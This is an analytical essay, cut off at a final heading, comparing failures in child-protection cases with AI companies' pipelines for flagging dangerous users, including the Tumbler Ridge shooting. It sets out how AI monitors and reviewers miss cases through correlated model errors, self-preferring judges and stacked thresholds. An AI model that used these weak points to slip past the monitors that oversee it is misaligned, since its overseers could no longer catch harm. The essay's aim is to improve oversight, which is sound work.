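Reviewers at an AI company could repeat the mistake Haringey made with the scabies diagnosis. Suppose a reviewer reads a conversation in which a man complains about his former manager, decides that he is only venting, and closes the flag. A month later, the monitor flags him again for asking about the manager's daily routine. If the screen shows "previously reviewed, no risk", the second reviewer may assume the earlier decision also covers the new flag, just as Haringey used Schwartz's diagnosis to answer Rossiter.

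There is experimental evidence that people accept wrong verdicts from AI systems. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check labels that an AI system had suggested. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged put less effort into the task and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who viewed it favourably. The first result is more useful to a company, because a reviewer who escalates a case often has to write it up, while closing it may take one click.

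Expertise does not seem to be enough protection. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other half.

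Some of the gap may come from the help that the other doctors lost rather than from deference, because the comparison group had good advice instead of no advice. A third group working unaided would have made the study more informative. Even so, Qazi and colleagues tested something close to what happened in Brent, where trained people received a confident but incomplete diagnosis and were free to question it.

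Neither experiment involved staff reviewing dangerous users or AI agents. The experiments support the idea that people defer to automated verdicts in similar tasks, but it is still an inference that safety reviewers at AI companies do the same. How much they defer would depend on details that companies rarely publish, such as whether reviewers see the monitor's score before they read the conversation.

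### Models that make the same mistakes

A company might have a second AI model check the first because a human reviewer might defer to the first model's answer. But if the two models tend to fail on the same cases, the second will miss much of what the first missed, even if neither sees the other's answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using results from two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Errors were more alike when the models came from the same company or had a similar design, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated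 errors even when both their companies and designs differed.

The 60% figure cannot be used directly in the formula for correlated misses, because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, while the formula requires how often both are wrong. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would make two good models look wrong together. Still, the general pattern is a reason not to choose the two most accurate models available and assume that they fail independently.

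Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A model grading other models' answers also tended to give higher marks to those whose mistakes resembled its own. It may therefore be lenient toward errors it would have made itself.

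Models can also favour their own output, though a strong model may do so because its answers are better. To separate bias from quality, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used problems in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming with verifiable answers. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. But when a strong model was wrong, it was more likely than a weaker one to prefer its wrong answer to a correct alternative. The models did this less when they reasoned at length before judging.

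This would matter if a company used the same model to write code as an agent and to monitor that code. The monitor would probably judge well most of the time but do worst on the agent's own mistakes.

These studies measured errors on test questions and similar tasks, and none shows two safety monitors letting the same dangerous case through. Experiments provide good evidence that models share errors, and monitors built on those models very likely do too, but the size of the correlation in a working pipeline is unknown. It could be lower than in these studies if the monitors look for different things, or higher if one company trained both on the same examples of misconduct.

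### Whether independence can be restored

One could reasonably reply that all this describes badly designed checks. A company could use models from different developers, give each layer different evidence, or hide the first verdict from the second reviewer. Each would help with a different part of the problem.

Choosing a model from another developer should lower the correlation, because Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors. If the correlation fell from 0.5 to 0.3 in the earlier example, the two checks would both miss 8.8% of dangerous cases instead of 12%. That is a useful gain, but 8.8% is still more than twice the 4% they would both miss if their errors were independent. The company would also have to test the pair on dangerous cases, because having different developers is weak evidence that two accurate models miss different cases.

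A second monitor that looks at different evidence can catch more of the dangerous cases the first one misses than a more accurate monitor that looks at the same evidence. Imagine a company whose existing monitor misses 20% of dangerous cases and which can add one of two others. One also misses 20%, but its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the existing monitor's. The other misses 30%, but independently, because it looks at something else. The company would miss 12% of cases with the first and 6% (0.2 × 0.3) with the second. The independent monitor would remain the better choice until it missed 60% of cases by itself. For an AI agent, one monitor might read the agent's written reasoning while another compares the files on the computer before and after the task. Independent evidence is harder to find when the danger comes from a user, because the company may have only the conversation,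 and every monitor will read the same words.

In Victoria's case, Hines and Dewar could have got different evidence by telephoning Avril Cameron, but neither interviewed her. Cameron had never seen Victoria scratch herself, and knew that Kouao had blamed the cuts on Victoria playing with razor blades or cutting herself with them. She also knew that Victoria chatted happily until someone asked about her injuries. In Arthur's case new evidence did arrive, but the manager who received the photographs already had an explanation for the bruises. New evidence is more useful if someone assesses it before hearing what their colleagues concluded.

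Blind review prevents copying by hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer. If copying causes all of the correlation, blind review would cut the misses in the example from 12% to 4%, but if hard cases cause all of it, misses would stay at 12%. A company could find out which applies by showing the first verdict to a random half of its second reviewers and hiding it from the rest. If both groups missed the same cases, hiding the verdict would not reduce misses.

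Blind review also does not settle what to do when reviewers disagree. Schwartz said that she read the earlier notes and examined Victoria herself before reaching a different conclusion from Ajayi-Obe. The hospital then had two conflicting opinions, and it kept the senior doctor's. Laming recommended that doctors who disagree about possible deliberate harm hold a recorded discussion before anyone rejects the suspicion. He also wanted any later assessment to address every concern already raised. If Schwartz had gone through the body diagram mark by mark, she would have had to account for the injuries that scabies did not explain.

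An AI company could apply the same rule to a flag on which two reviewers disagree, and keep the case open until someone has dealt with each warning sign. This would mean more work on harmless cases. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, adding a second monitor of the same kind, with independent false alarms, would raise the number of false alarms from about 1,000 to about 1,990. Unless the company also hired more reviewers, each reviewer would have less time per flag and more reason to accept the first plausible explanation.

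## When each layer has a different threshold

Reviewers who have plenty of time and form their own opinions can still fail to act on a dangerous case if each layer acts only on cases above its own threshold. This can happen when the sender thinks a case is serious but it falls below the receiver's threshold. In October 2019, for example, two constables sent AR's case to the Lancashire hub as high risk, and hub staff passed it down to early help.

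The other cause is that staff deal with several small warning signs one at a time, each below the threshold, and nobody adds them up. This involves no disagreement, and because each judgement looks reasonable on its own, there may be no frustrated sender like Joanne Hodson to show that something is wrong.

A lower threshold, or a way to challenge refusals, would help when layers have different thresholds. Both are poorly suited to weak signals, because a hub would have to react strongly to every small bruise instead of considering the bruises together.

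### What three layers lose

Suppose a company has a monitor, a team of reviewers and a team of investigators who decide whether to call the police. The monitor passes on 90% of truly dangerous cases, the reviewers pass on 70% of those they receive, and the investigators refer 50% of what reaches them:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315

Of 100 dangerous cases, 90 reach the reviewers, 63 reach the investigators and 31 or 32 reach the police. No single layer performs terribly, but together they lose more than two thirds of the dangerous cases.

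The investigators account for the largest loss. If they referred 70% of the cases they received, the total would rise to 44.1%, whereas a perfect monitor would raise it only to 35%. A company that measured only its monitor's accuracy could spend a year improving the monitor when raising the investigators' referral rate would help more.

These percentages describe what each layer does with the cases it receives. If they described how each layer would judge all 100 cases, the result would depend on how far the layers agreed. If the layers ranked every case in the same order, 50 would get through, because any case serious enough for the strictest layer would also meet the other two layers' thresholds. If their judgements were independent, 31.5 would get through on average.

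Companies accept these losses because the same layers remove false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, the monitor caught nine of the ten dangerous ones and wrongly flagged about 1,000 others. If reviewers and investigators each dismissed 90% of the false alarms they saw, and kept 70% and 50% of the real cases respectively, the police would receive about 13 conversations, three of them dangerous. A police force could follow up that many properly. Without those two layers, it would receive all 1,009. But the company would also drop six of the nine dangerous conversations its monitor had caught.

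### Five reports about Star Hobson

Savannah Brockhill murdered 16-month-old Star Hobson in Keighley, near Bradford, on 22 September 2020. Star's mother, Frankie Smith, had become pregnant at 17 and had begun a relationship with Brockhill around October 2019. Brockhill had a history of domestic abuse and had been under a restraining order in 2015. A court later convicted Brockhill of murder and Smith of causing or allowing Star's death.

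Friends and relatives contacted the authorities five times in about eight months. Swindon Safeguarding Partnership's *Star's Story* gives the sequence:

| Date in 2020 | What someone reported | What the agencies did |
|---|---|---|
| January | A friend who often looked after Star described abuse between Smith and Brockhill, and said that Brockhill physically punished Star. | The police checked on Star and a social worker assessed the family. Social care found that the main need was housing, wrote to the housing department and closed the case. |
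| 4 May | Star's great-grandmother, who had cared for her that spring, made a referral. | A social worker visited unannounced the next day and saw no injuries. Smith said the referral was malicious because the great-grandmother disapproved of same-sex relationships. |
| 21 June | Star's father had photographs of bruises on her face. | A police officer saw three bruises. A medical examination that day found them consistent with Smith's story that Star had hit her head on a coffee table. Social care closed the case on 8 July. |
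| 31 August | Star's father told the police about a video of new bruises, which looked like finger marks. | Officers tried to visit, but learned that Star was supposedly in Scotland. |
| 2 September | Star's great-grandfather told social care about the same video. | A social worker visited on 4 September, saw bruises that seemed normal, and judged the referral malicious. |

The family's GP surgery was dealing with separate problems. On 1 September Smith phoned to say Star had fallen on steps and had a swollen, infected cut on her lip. The surgery put a safeguarding note on Star's file and asked a health visitor to advise Smith on preventing accidents. Smith declined a face-to-face appointment on 4 September, then phoned that evening about blisters on Star's tongue. She said they were on the way to Doncaster and could not come in. On 7 September she told a GP that Star was better, and no professional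 saw Star or spoke to Smith after that.

Each episode had a possible innocent explanation. Toddlers walk into tables, and the doctors in June may have been right that a table could have caused those bruises. But agencies also needed to ask how often a child who was safe at home would have this history: a friend's report of physical punishment, photographs of a bruised face, apparent finger marks and an infected lip, all before she was 16 months old.

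In September, a social worker at the local hub looked back through the records, noted that this was the second time Star had fallen, and arranged the visit partly because so many relatives had raised concerns. But the records also showed that social care had filed the great-grandmother's referral as malicious and the other concerns as unsubstantiated. The earlier episodes therefore made the new report look less credible, when they should have made it more worrying.

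The social worker who visited in September had neither the video nor the photograph that the police had received. As in the case of Arthur's bruises, the visit therefore could not resolve the concern that had prompted it.

Social care had some reason to be cautious about the family's complaints, because relatives who dislike a new partner sometimes make false reports, and several complaints from one feud may be little stronger evidence than one. But the first warning came from a friend, and the later ones came with pictures. A motive for complaining is also weak evidence that a complaint is false, because even a hostile relative is more likely to ring social care after seeing a bruise.

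### Adding up weak signals

The odds calculation from the earlier example of poor information sharing can also combine several warning signs, with each sign multiplying the odds of danger. If 30% of dangerous people and 10% of harmless people show a sign, seeing it triples the odds.

Five independent signs of this strength multiply the odds by 243:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

Now suppose that staff act only on evidence that multiplies the odds by at least 50. Someone who judges each sign separately will never act, however many they see, because each sign multiplies the odds by only 3, but someone who combines the signs will act on the fourth, when the odds have been multiplied by 81.

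Acting on the total can still be a mistake when danger is very rare. If one person in 10,000 is dangerous, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. After five signs they are 243 to 9,999, a probability of about 2.4%. About 41 harmless people show all five signs for every dangerous person who does.

The starting rate makes a large difference. If one in 100 toddlers referred to social care is in grave danger, the same five signs would raise the risk to 71%, which would easily justify a strategy discussion. Child protection staff therefore have more to gain from adding up weak signals than an AI company does when it scans millions of mostly harmless users.

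Waiting for all five signs would also miss nearly every dangerous user. If one in 10,000 users is dangerous, 10 million users would include 1,000 dangerous ones. If each sign appears independently in 30% of dangerous users and 10% of harmless ones, only two or three of those 1,000 would show all five, along with about 100 harmless users. Requiring only four of the five would catch about 31 dangerous users, but also about 4,600 harmless ones.

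Multiplication is valid only when the signs are independent, apart from their link with danger. The reports of 31 August and 2 September about Star concerned the same video and should count once. If three of five signs are versions of one story, the total falls from 243 to 27, below the threshold of 50. A novelist who asks a chatbot about guns every day for a month produces dozens of signs with one harmless cause, so a monitor that only counted violent messages would flag many novelists.

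Whether a 2.4% risk justifies a response depends on the response. Having a reviewer spend an hour reading each person's full history might be well worthwhile, even if 41 hours are wasted for each dangerous person. Sending armed officers to 41 harmless people's homes would be much harder to defend. An organisation with a range of responses can set a low threshold for the mild ones and a high threshold for the drastic ones.

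### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, injured about two dozen other people and killed herself. On 21 February, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

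In a letter to Canadian ministers, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her but did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. She later used a second account, which the company discovered only after the attack.

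In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Staff may still have followed the rules and applied the threshold correctly, in which case the threshold itself was the problem.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported a disagreement inside OpenAI, but two summaries of its report differ slightly on who decided not to call the police. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, Van Rootselaar described gun violence scenarios over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed them. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police, but management decided against it. According to *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI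 failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group itself made the decision after a debate.

Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued in April, accusing OpenAI and Altman of failing to alert the police and of aiding and abetting it. According to one complaint, the monitor flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the force that polices Tumbler Ridge.

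On 2 September another 30 people who had been present at the shooting, including students and teachers, filed complaints newly alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators with Altman's approval. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiffs believe but do not know first-hand. British Columbia's government sued OpenAI later that month, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026).

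Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said they report to him, and that political and public relations concerns play no role. His denials cover who made the decision and why, but not whether any investigator recommended a referral.

OpenAI has also asked the California court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that British Columbia's courts should hear them because the shooting involves local police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This argument is about where to hold a trial, but it has something in common with the Southport hearings, where witnesses tended to point to other agencies. In both cases, the other bodies did have a part.

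The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge ordered that the chat logs be released five days later, except for conversations about making weapons or explosives. The logs should help to show what the reviewers could have seen in June 2025, but only OpenAI's internal records can show why it decided as it did.

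Even in OpenAI's version of events, the user's account met the threshold for a ban but not for a referral, so this is an observed case of an AI company's threshold excluding someone who turned out to be dangerous. The further claim that staff thought the case was serious and managers did not relies on the press reports and the lawsuits.

### Target, means and timing

O'Leary writes that OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible because a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. This implies that the old test relied heavily on whom the user meant to attack, how and when. These details make a threat more credible, and the police can use them to work out whom to protect and how soon.

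It is unclear whether reviewers had to find all three of a target, a weapon and a time. If they did, the test would have missed many real plans. Suppose that 60% of people planning an attack mention a target to a chatbot, 60% mention a weapon and 30% mention a time. If these are independent, only 10.8% mention all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3). A test with several requirements misses cases in the same way as several layers in series.

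The timing requirement fits this case especially badly, because the attack came eight months after the ban. If Van Rootselaar had no date in mind in June, reviewers could reasonably have decided that violence was not imminent. Imminence is a sensible test for sending a patrol car that night, but a poor one for deciding whether anyone should look into a user who has spent several days describing gun violence. Likely harm is enough to meet the English threshold for a strategy discussion, even without a date.

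Under the revised criteria, staff can refer a user who may pose a risk of imminent violence even if the user has not discussed a target, means or timing. OpenAI still describes the standard as an "imminent and credible" risk, so the main change is what evidence can meet it.

O'Leary says that under the new criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. This is a useful admission but weak evidence that the new criteria work well. Anyone can easily write rules that cover a case whose outcome is known, and O'Leary was writing two weeks after the attack to a government that had told OpenAI to change quickly or face new rules. OpenAI could test the criteria by applying the old and new versions to every account it banned for violence in 2025, using reviewers who did not know what any of the users later did. This would show how many more people the new criteria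 would refer to the police than the old ones.

O'Leary says that OpenAI began working with experts on its criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the shooting. The letter does not make clear whether the new criteria were in use by early February, but if they were, OpenAI had a banned account that met them and did not go back to it. Any organisation that lowers a threshold has closed files that would now count as serious, and unless someone rereads them, the change protects people only from new cases.

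OpenAI's reviewers also seem to have had few options between a ban and a call to the police. When the only outside response is as drastic as calling the police, the threshold for using it has to be high. An English hub, by contrast, can offer early help or begin an assessment, so its staff can respond to a moderate concern without treating it as an emergency.

One possible middle option is a Situation Table, which some Canadian towns have. Police, health and social services use it to discuss people at high risk and try to connect them with help. Smithers RCMP's *Provincial funding supports broader response to rising wellness checks* (2026) describes new money for one in Smithers, another small town in northern British Columbia. Weaker evidence might be enough for a referral to such a group than for an urgent call to the police, although there is no sign that AI companies have tried this.

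### What the police already knew

RCMP officers had gone to Van Rootselaar's home multiple times over several years because of concerns about her mental health, according to Deputy Commissioner Dwayne McDonald, quoted in Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). They had detained her for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act more than once, and some of these detentions ended with a trip to hospital. Police had also seized guns from the home "a couple of years" earlier, but the guns were returned after a successful court petition.

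The returned guns do not seem to have been the main weapons. B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) states that police had never before seized either the shotgun believed to have killed the two victims at the home or the main gun used at the school. The origin of the school gun was unknown. Bronskill (2026) reported in *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* that the RCMP was still withholding details of the guns in late September.

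Much else about the police's role remains hidden. *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026) reports that a group of news organisations went to court for records and obtained hundreds of heavily redacted pages. In March the chief coroner announced a public inquest with a jury (BC Coroners Service, *Chief coroner's statement on Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). The inquest will consider the role of AI, how Van Rootselaar got the weapons and whether mental health services were available, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

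Public information suggests that the police and OpenAI had different parts of the warning. The police knew about a teenager with repeated mental health crises, in a home that had contained guns. OpenAI knew about a user who described gun violence. The Decoder adds that Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping centre on Roblox, a gaming platform. Many harmless people fit each of these descriptions, but very few fit all of them. So, as in Star's case, weak signals may not have been put together, although different organisations held them.

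A referral in June 2025 would have given the RCMP a chance to connect OpenAI's information with its own. Canadian law lets officers act on such information by seizing guns without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a person's access to them endangers that person or others.

Whether this would have prevented the attack is much less certain than in AR's case, where a search would probably have led to a prison sentence. In Tumbler Ridge, nobody has established publicly where the gun used at the school came from or whether it was in the home eight months earlier. Police had also already visited the home many times and removed guns from it once, without lasting effect.

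### The cost of a lower threshold

With a lower threshold, the company would have referred this account to the police, along with many others like it. The first drawback is the loss of privacy. To make more referrals, staff would have to read more private conversations, most of them between harmless people and a chatbot they trusted. Some users might then stop confiding in it, including people who are thinking about violence and might have accepted help, and the company would lose some of the warning signs it was trying to catch.

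The Canadian Press reports that OpenAI also cited privacy law in court, relying on British Columbia's privacy law and a US statute on disclosing electronic communications when it tried to keep the chat logs sealed. The judge found that the reference to provincial law was too vague and that OpenAI had not shown that the US statute applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling concerns court records, so it does not settle when a company may voluntarily give a conversation to the police.

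Wrongful police contact is a more direct harm. Officers who arrive without warning may frighten someone who has only written an unpleasant story, and a visit to a person in a mental health crisis can go badly. Police may also be sent to the wrong person. After the shooting, people wrongly accused someone in Ontario with a similar name, and B.C. RCMP had to announce that this person was not involved. A company that knows a user only by a name and an email address could make a similar mistake.

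The organisations that receive referrals also have limited time. Smithers RCMP dealt with 25 wellness checks in January 2025 and 43 in January 2026. The detachment links these calls to mental health crises, medical concerns, unstable housing and similar problems, and does not mention AI companies. One extra referral a week would add about a tenth to the January 2026 workload. That might be manageable, but AI companies have hundreds of millions of users, and small police stations would receive referrals from several companies.

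Lowering the threshold at one layer can increase the number of dangerous cases missed overall if it overloads the next layer. Suppose a police unit receives 50 referrals a week, five of them dangerous, and recognises four of the five. The sender then lowers its threshold, and the unit receives 100 referrals a week, six of them dangerous. Officers now have half as much time for each referral and recognise only 60% of the dangerous ones, an average of 3.6 a week instead of four.

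Something similar has happened in child protection after well-publicised deaths. In November 2008 the English press heavily covered the death of Peter Connelly, a toddler in Haringey whom social workers, doctors and police had all seen. Official figures show that referrals to children's social care in England rose by about 10% in the year to March 2010, to roughly 600,000. Councils' applications to courts for care or supervision orders rose by more than a third.

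The rise in referrals and applications suggests that publicity about one death can change thresholds across a whole country, including in places where the old thresholds may have been about right. But these figures do not show that the extra referrals were mostly false alarms. Councils have to present evidence to a court, so some of the extra applications probably concerned children whom social workers should have protected sooner. After Tumbler Ridge, B.C. RCMP warned that publicity can increase false reports but can also bring forward serious complaints.

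AI companies may now be under similar pressure. Before Tumbler Ridge, an unnecessary referral could damage users' trust in a company, while the harm from a missed referral fell mainly on strangers. Dozens of lawsuits have made missed referrals expensive for the company too. The cheapest response might be to refer almost every doubtful case and then treat the risk as the police's problem, as Lancashire Constabulary regarded its role as complete after each referral about AR.

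David Eby, British Columbia's premier, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the police. A common standard would stop each company from choosing whichever kind of error harms it least. But to set that standard sensibly, the government would need to know how many people the companies refer and how many of them turn out to be dangerous. The companies can count their referrals, but only the police can report what they found when they followed up.

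## When no one holds the whole record

Sara Sharif's case is harder to excuse than Tumbler Ridge, because one council had many of the warning signs in its own files. Surrey County Council knew Sara's family before she was born in January 2013. On 8 August 2023 her father, Urfan Sharif, and her stepmother, Beinash Batool, murdered her at their home in Woking.

Surrey's safeguarding partnership published its case review on 13 November 2025. The reviewers, Jane Wonnacott, a former senior social worker, and Russell Wate, a former homicide detective, heard from more than 40 practitioners, two sets of neighbours and several relatives, including Sharif. The Transparency Project's *Sara Sharif* (2025), from a charity that explains the family courts, reproduces their eight findings. Several times over ten years, someone knew an important fact about the family that did not reach the person who had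 to make a decision.

### What the judge did not hear

In November 2015 a family court decided that Sara should live with her mother. It allowed Sharif only supervised contact and required him to attend a programme for perpetrators of domestic abuse. Serious incidents came to light during the programme, and he never completed it. According to *Sara Sharif*, a chronology by the training company SSS Learning, nobody uploaded this information to the main child record.

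Sara moved in with Sharif and Batool in 2019, and the case went back to court. The council had to write a section 7 report, which advises a family judge on a child's welfare. It assigned this to an inexperienced social worker, who did not go through the council's files thoroughly. The request for GP records came back blank. Sara's older half-sibling had described physical abuse by both parents while in foster care, but nobody contacted the half-sibling's social worker.

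The judge, Alison Raeside, had by chance sat at earlier hearings about the family, but nobody reminded her of some key facts. BBC News' *Lack of trust and racism concerns* gives Sharif's past violence to the children and the unfinished programme as examples. Both parents supported Sara's move to her father, though her mother did so under pressure, so nobody in the courtroom argued against it. Sara's mother, who is Polish, had told social workers about Sharif's abuse, but she had no interpreter at these hearings. In October 2019 the court ordered that Sara live with her father.

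Wonnacott and Wate write that "with hindsight" the couple should never have been trusted with Sara. Their criticism of the court report doesn't depend on hindsight, because the files were available in 2019. But a full report might not have changed the order, since both parents wanted the same thing.

### Three bruises in March 2023

In March 2023 Sara missed two days of school and came back with bruises on her cheek, eye and chin, one the size of a golf ball. She had been bubbly and loved singing, but now she was quiet and kept her headscarf pulled down over her face. Schools Week's *Sara Sharif* reports that Sara said a sibling had punched her, and that Batool gave the headteacher differing explanations. The school referred Sara to the council's hub.

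Hub staff rated the referral amber, which gave them 24 hours to decide what to do. A social worker telephoned or met Sharif, who said that Sara had marks from the machines she was attached to as a premature baby. This was a lie and did not match what Sara had told the school. The social worker did not ask the school about the change in her behaviour or ask the police what they knew about the family. The hub closed the case with no social work action.

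The police and the council both knew about Sharif's history of domestic abuse. BBC News' *Council visited wrong home before Sara Sharif's murder* quotes the review's finding that the council had plenty of files on the family but "there was no time to explore this in depth". A call to the police would therefore have been a second way to find a history already in the council's own system.

The social worker was following the team's usual practice. Police checks were officially standard for such referrals, but the team made them only when someone had directly accused an adult. This rule was circular, because a check can itself reveal reasons to suspect an adult. Sara had blamed a sibling, so the team made no check, although one would have given staff a strong reason to doubt the family's explanations.

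Staff could ask for more time on a case, but they rarely did because there were so many referrals. The hub receives about 5,000 contacts a month, according to Surrey County Council's *Minutes of the meeting of the Children, Families, Lifelong Learning and Culture* (2025). If reading a family's full history took an hour, and a social worker had 150 working hours a month, the reading alone would be full-time work for 33 social workers. The council says that each child's record now includes a summary of earlier work. That should save a lot of time, but the writer of a summary can leave out an important detail, as the doctors did when they passed on Victoria Climbié's scabies diagnosis.

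### The old address

On 17 April 2023, Sara's parents told her school that they would educate her at home. Under Surrey's policy, staff should have visited within ten days. They postponed the visit several times and did not set out until 7 August, sixteen weeks after the parents' message.

The family had recently moved from West Byfleet to Woking. The school put the new address on its referral form, and the council owned both homes. But the old address remained on the system that the home education team used, so its staff went to the old home the day before Sara died. They realised their mistake back at the office and put off the next visit until September.

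Press accounts differ slightly on the timing of the visit. In *Council staff visited wrong house before Sara Sharif's murder*, Eichler (2025) puts it three days before Sara's death, apparently counting back from 10 August, when police found her body.

The delay was probably a more serious failure than the wrong address, though the address is the most memorable detail in the case. The reviewers think the abuse would probably have come to light if staff had followed the proper procedures. A visit to the right house on 7 August would have been a last chance to discover it, when Sara's injuries were "unbelievably severe", but parents can refuse these visits. Surrey told councillors that only 34% of families offered one in a recent year accepted. A refusal would at least have been a warning sign, whereas staff could learn nothing from visiting an empty or unfamiliar house.

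### Four places where a fact can stop

Information about Sara failed to reach decision-makers in four different ways, and each would need a different remedy:

| Fault | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | Neighbours heard worrying things but told no one, because they feared that people would call them racist. | Someone asking the neighbours |
| Someone recorded it but did not send it | Information about Sharif's failure to complete the abuse programme stayed out of the main child record. | A duty on programme staff to report back to social workers |
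| Someone sent it but the recipient did not read it | The school's form gave the new address, but the visitors used the old one. | Confirming the address with the school before setting out |
| Someone read it but missed its meaning | Hub staff knew about the bruises and accepted Sharif's explanation. | Comparing his explanation with Sara's and Batool's |

A shared database would mainly help when someone records a fact but doesn't pass it on. It would not have led the neighbours to speak up, and it would have added to a file that the social worker was already too overworked to read.

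Even fairly reliable agencies can lose part of a case. Suppose a hub manager needs four facts to see the danger: the bruises, the conflicting explanations, the change in the child's behaviour and the father's violence. If each reaches the manager with probability 0.7, independently of the others, all four arrive only 24% of the time:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

The probability can be as low as 0.7 without anyone being especially careless. If a fact has to be recorded, sent, read and understood, and each step works 91.5% of the time, the fact gets through about 70% of the time. The manager would do much better if any three of the four facts were enough, because at least three arrive 65% of the time.

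Facts that pass through the same person are not independent. In the extreme case, where one rushed social worker reads either the whole file or none of it, all four facts arrive 70% of the time and none arrive the other 30%. If the facts were independent, none would arrive less than 1% of the time. The manager may also be unable to tell that facts are missing, because a file missing two facts can look the same as a complete one. For example, Sara's blank GP checks could mean that her doctors had no concerns or that nobody had searched properly.

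### Whether Sara was hidden

The Victoria Climbié Foundation, a charity, rejects the idea that missing information was the main problem in Sara Sharif's case. Its *VCF Response to Child Safeguarding Practice Review for Sara Sharif* (2025) states that "Sara was not hidden". The charity argues that social services had known Sara all her life, that people had seen and documented her injuries, and that the agencies failed to use the powers they had. It accuses the government of being obsessed with "invisible" children and therefore expanding the state's powers while existing teams cannot cope with their current work.

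The review strongly supports this view of March 2023. Its first finding is that the hub did not follow the expected safeguarding process, and its first recommendation would require a strategy discussion whenever a child has bruising that suggests physical abuse. Bruises, conflicting explanations and a sudden change in behaviour were good reason to hold one without waiting for the whole record. The discussion would also have been the quickest way to assemble that record, since the police would have attended and could have brought Sharif's history with them.

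Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, read the review in a similar way. She said that professionals had the information they needed but lacked the curiosity to piece it together, as Local Government Lawyer's *Where children's guardian and social workers have opposing views* reports. She still wants every child to have a single identifying number, which would make records easier to join. The reviewers said that another popular remedy, a national register of children not in school, "would not have protected Sara". The council already knew that she was being educated at home.

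The charity's argument is weaker for the period after April 2023. Wonnacott and Wate conclude that the couple used home education to keep Sara "hidden from view" in her last weeks, and her headscarf had concealed injuries before that. Police later recovered messages in which Batool told her sisters about beatings, but no agency knew about them while Sara was alive. Sara was hidden by then, but the council knew that nobody was seeing her and had a policy for finding out how she was.

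The agencies had most of the facts between them, but Eyers points out in *Sara Sharif*, an analysis for a social work magazine, that no single agency had the complete picture and that the system did not require one to. The Independent's *Sara Sharif’s father and stepmother ‘should never have been trusted’* quotes the review's summary, which found that agencies lost opportunities to "join up all the dots". The charity is right that the hub had enough information to act in March, but the hub's staff were unlikely to use it properly when they had neither the time to read it nor the habit of asking for more.

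### One person with two accounts

An AI company can also record a warning about a dangerous person that does not reach whoever checks that person's next account. After OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, she used a second one, which the company discovered only after her name had become public.

Banning a user stops them from getting help with a violent plan through that account, but it also stops the company from monitoring someone it considers dangerous. If the user returns on a new account, the monitor has no history for them, so three weak signals on the first account are never combined with two on the second. A family that moves to another council's area can lose its history in a similar way, at least until the new council asks for the old one's files.

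OpenAI found the second account once it had a name to look for, which suggests that something in its records linked the account to her. But searching for one named person is much easier than comparing every new account with every banned user, so this does not prove that the company could easily have found her earlier. The court-ordered release of her chat logs may show how she used the second account. Even if she wrote nothing alarming on it, finding it would have given reviewers a reason to reconsider their decision not to call the police.

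### What OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face attack

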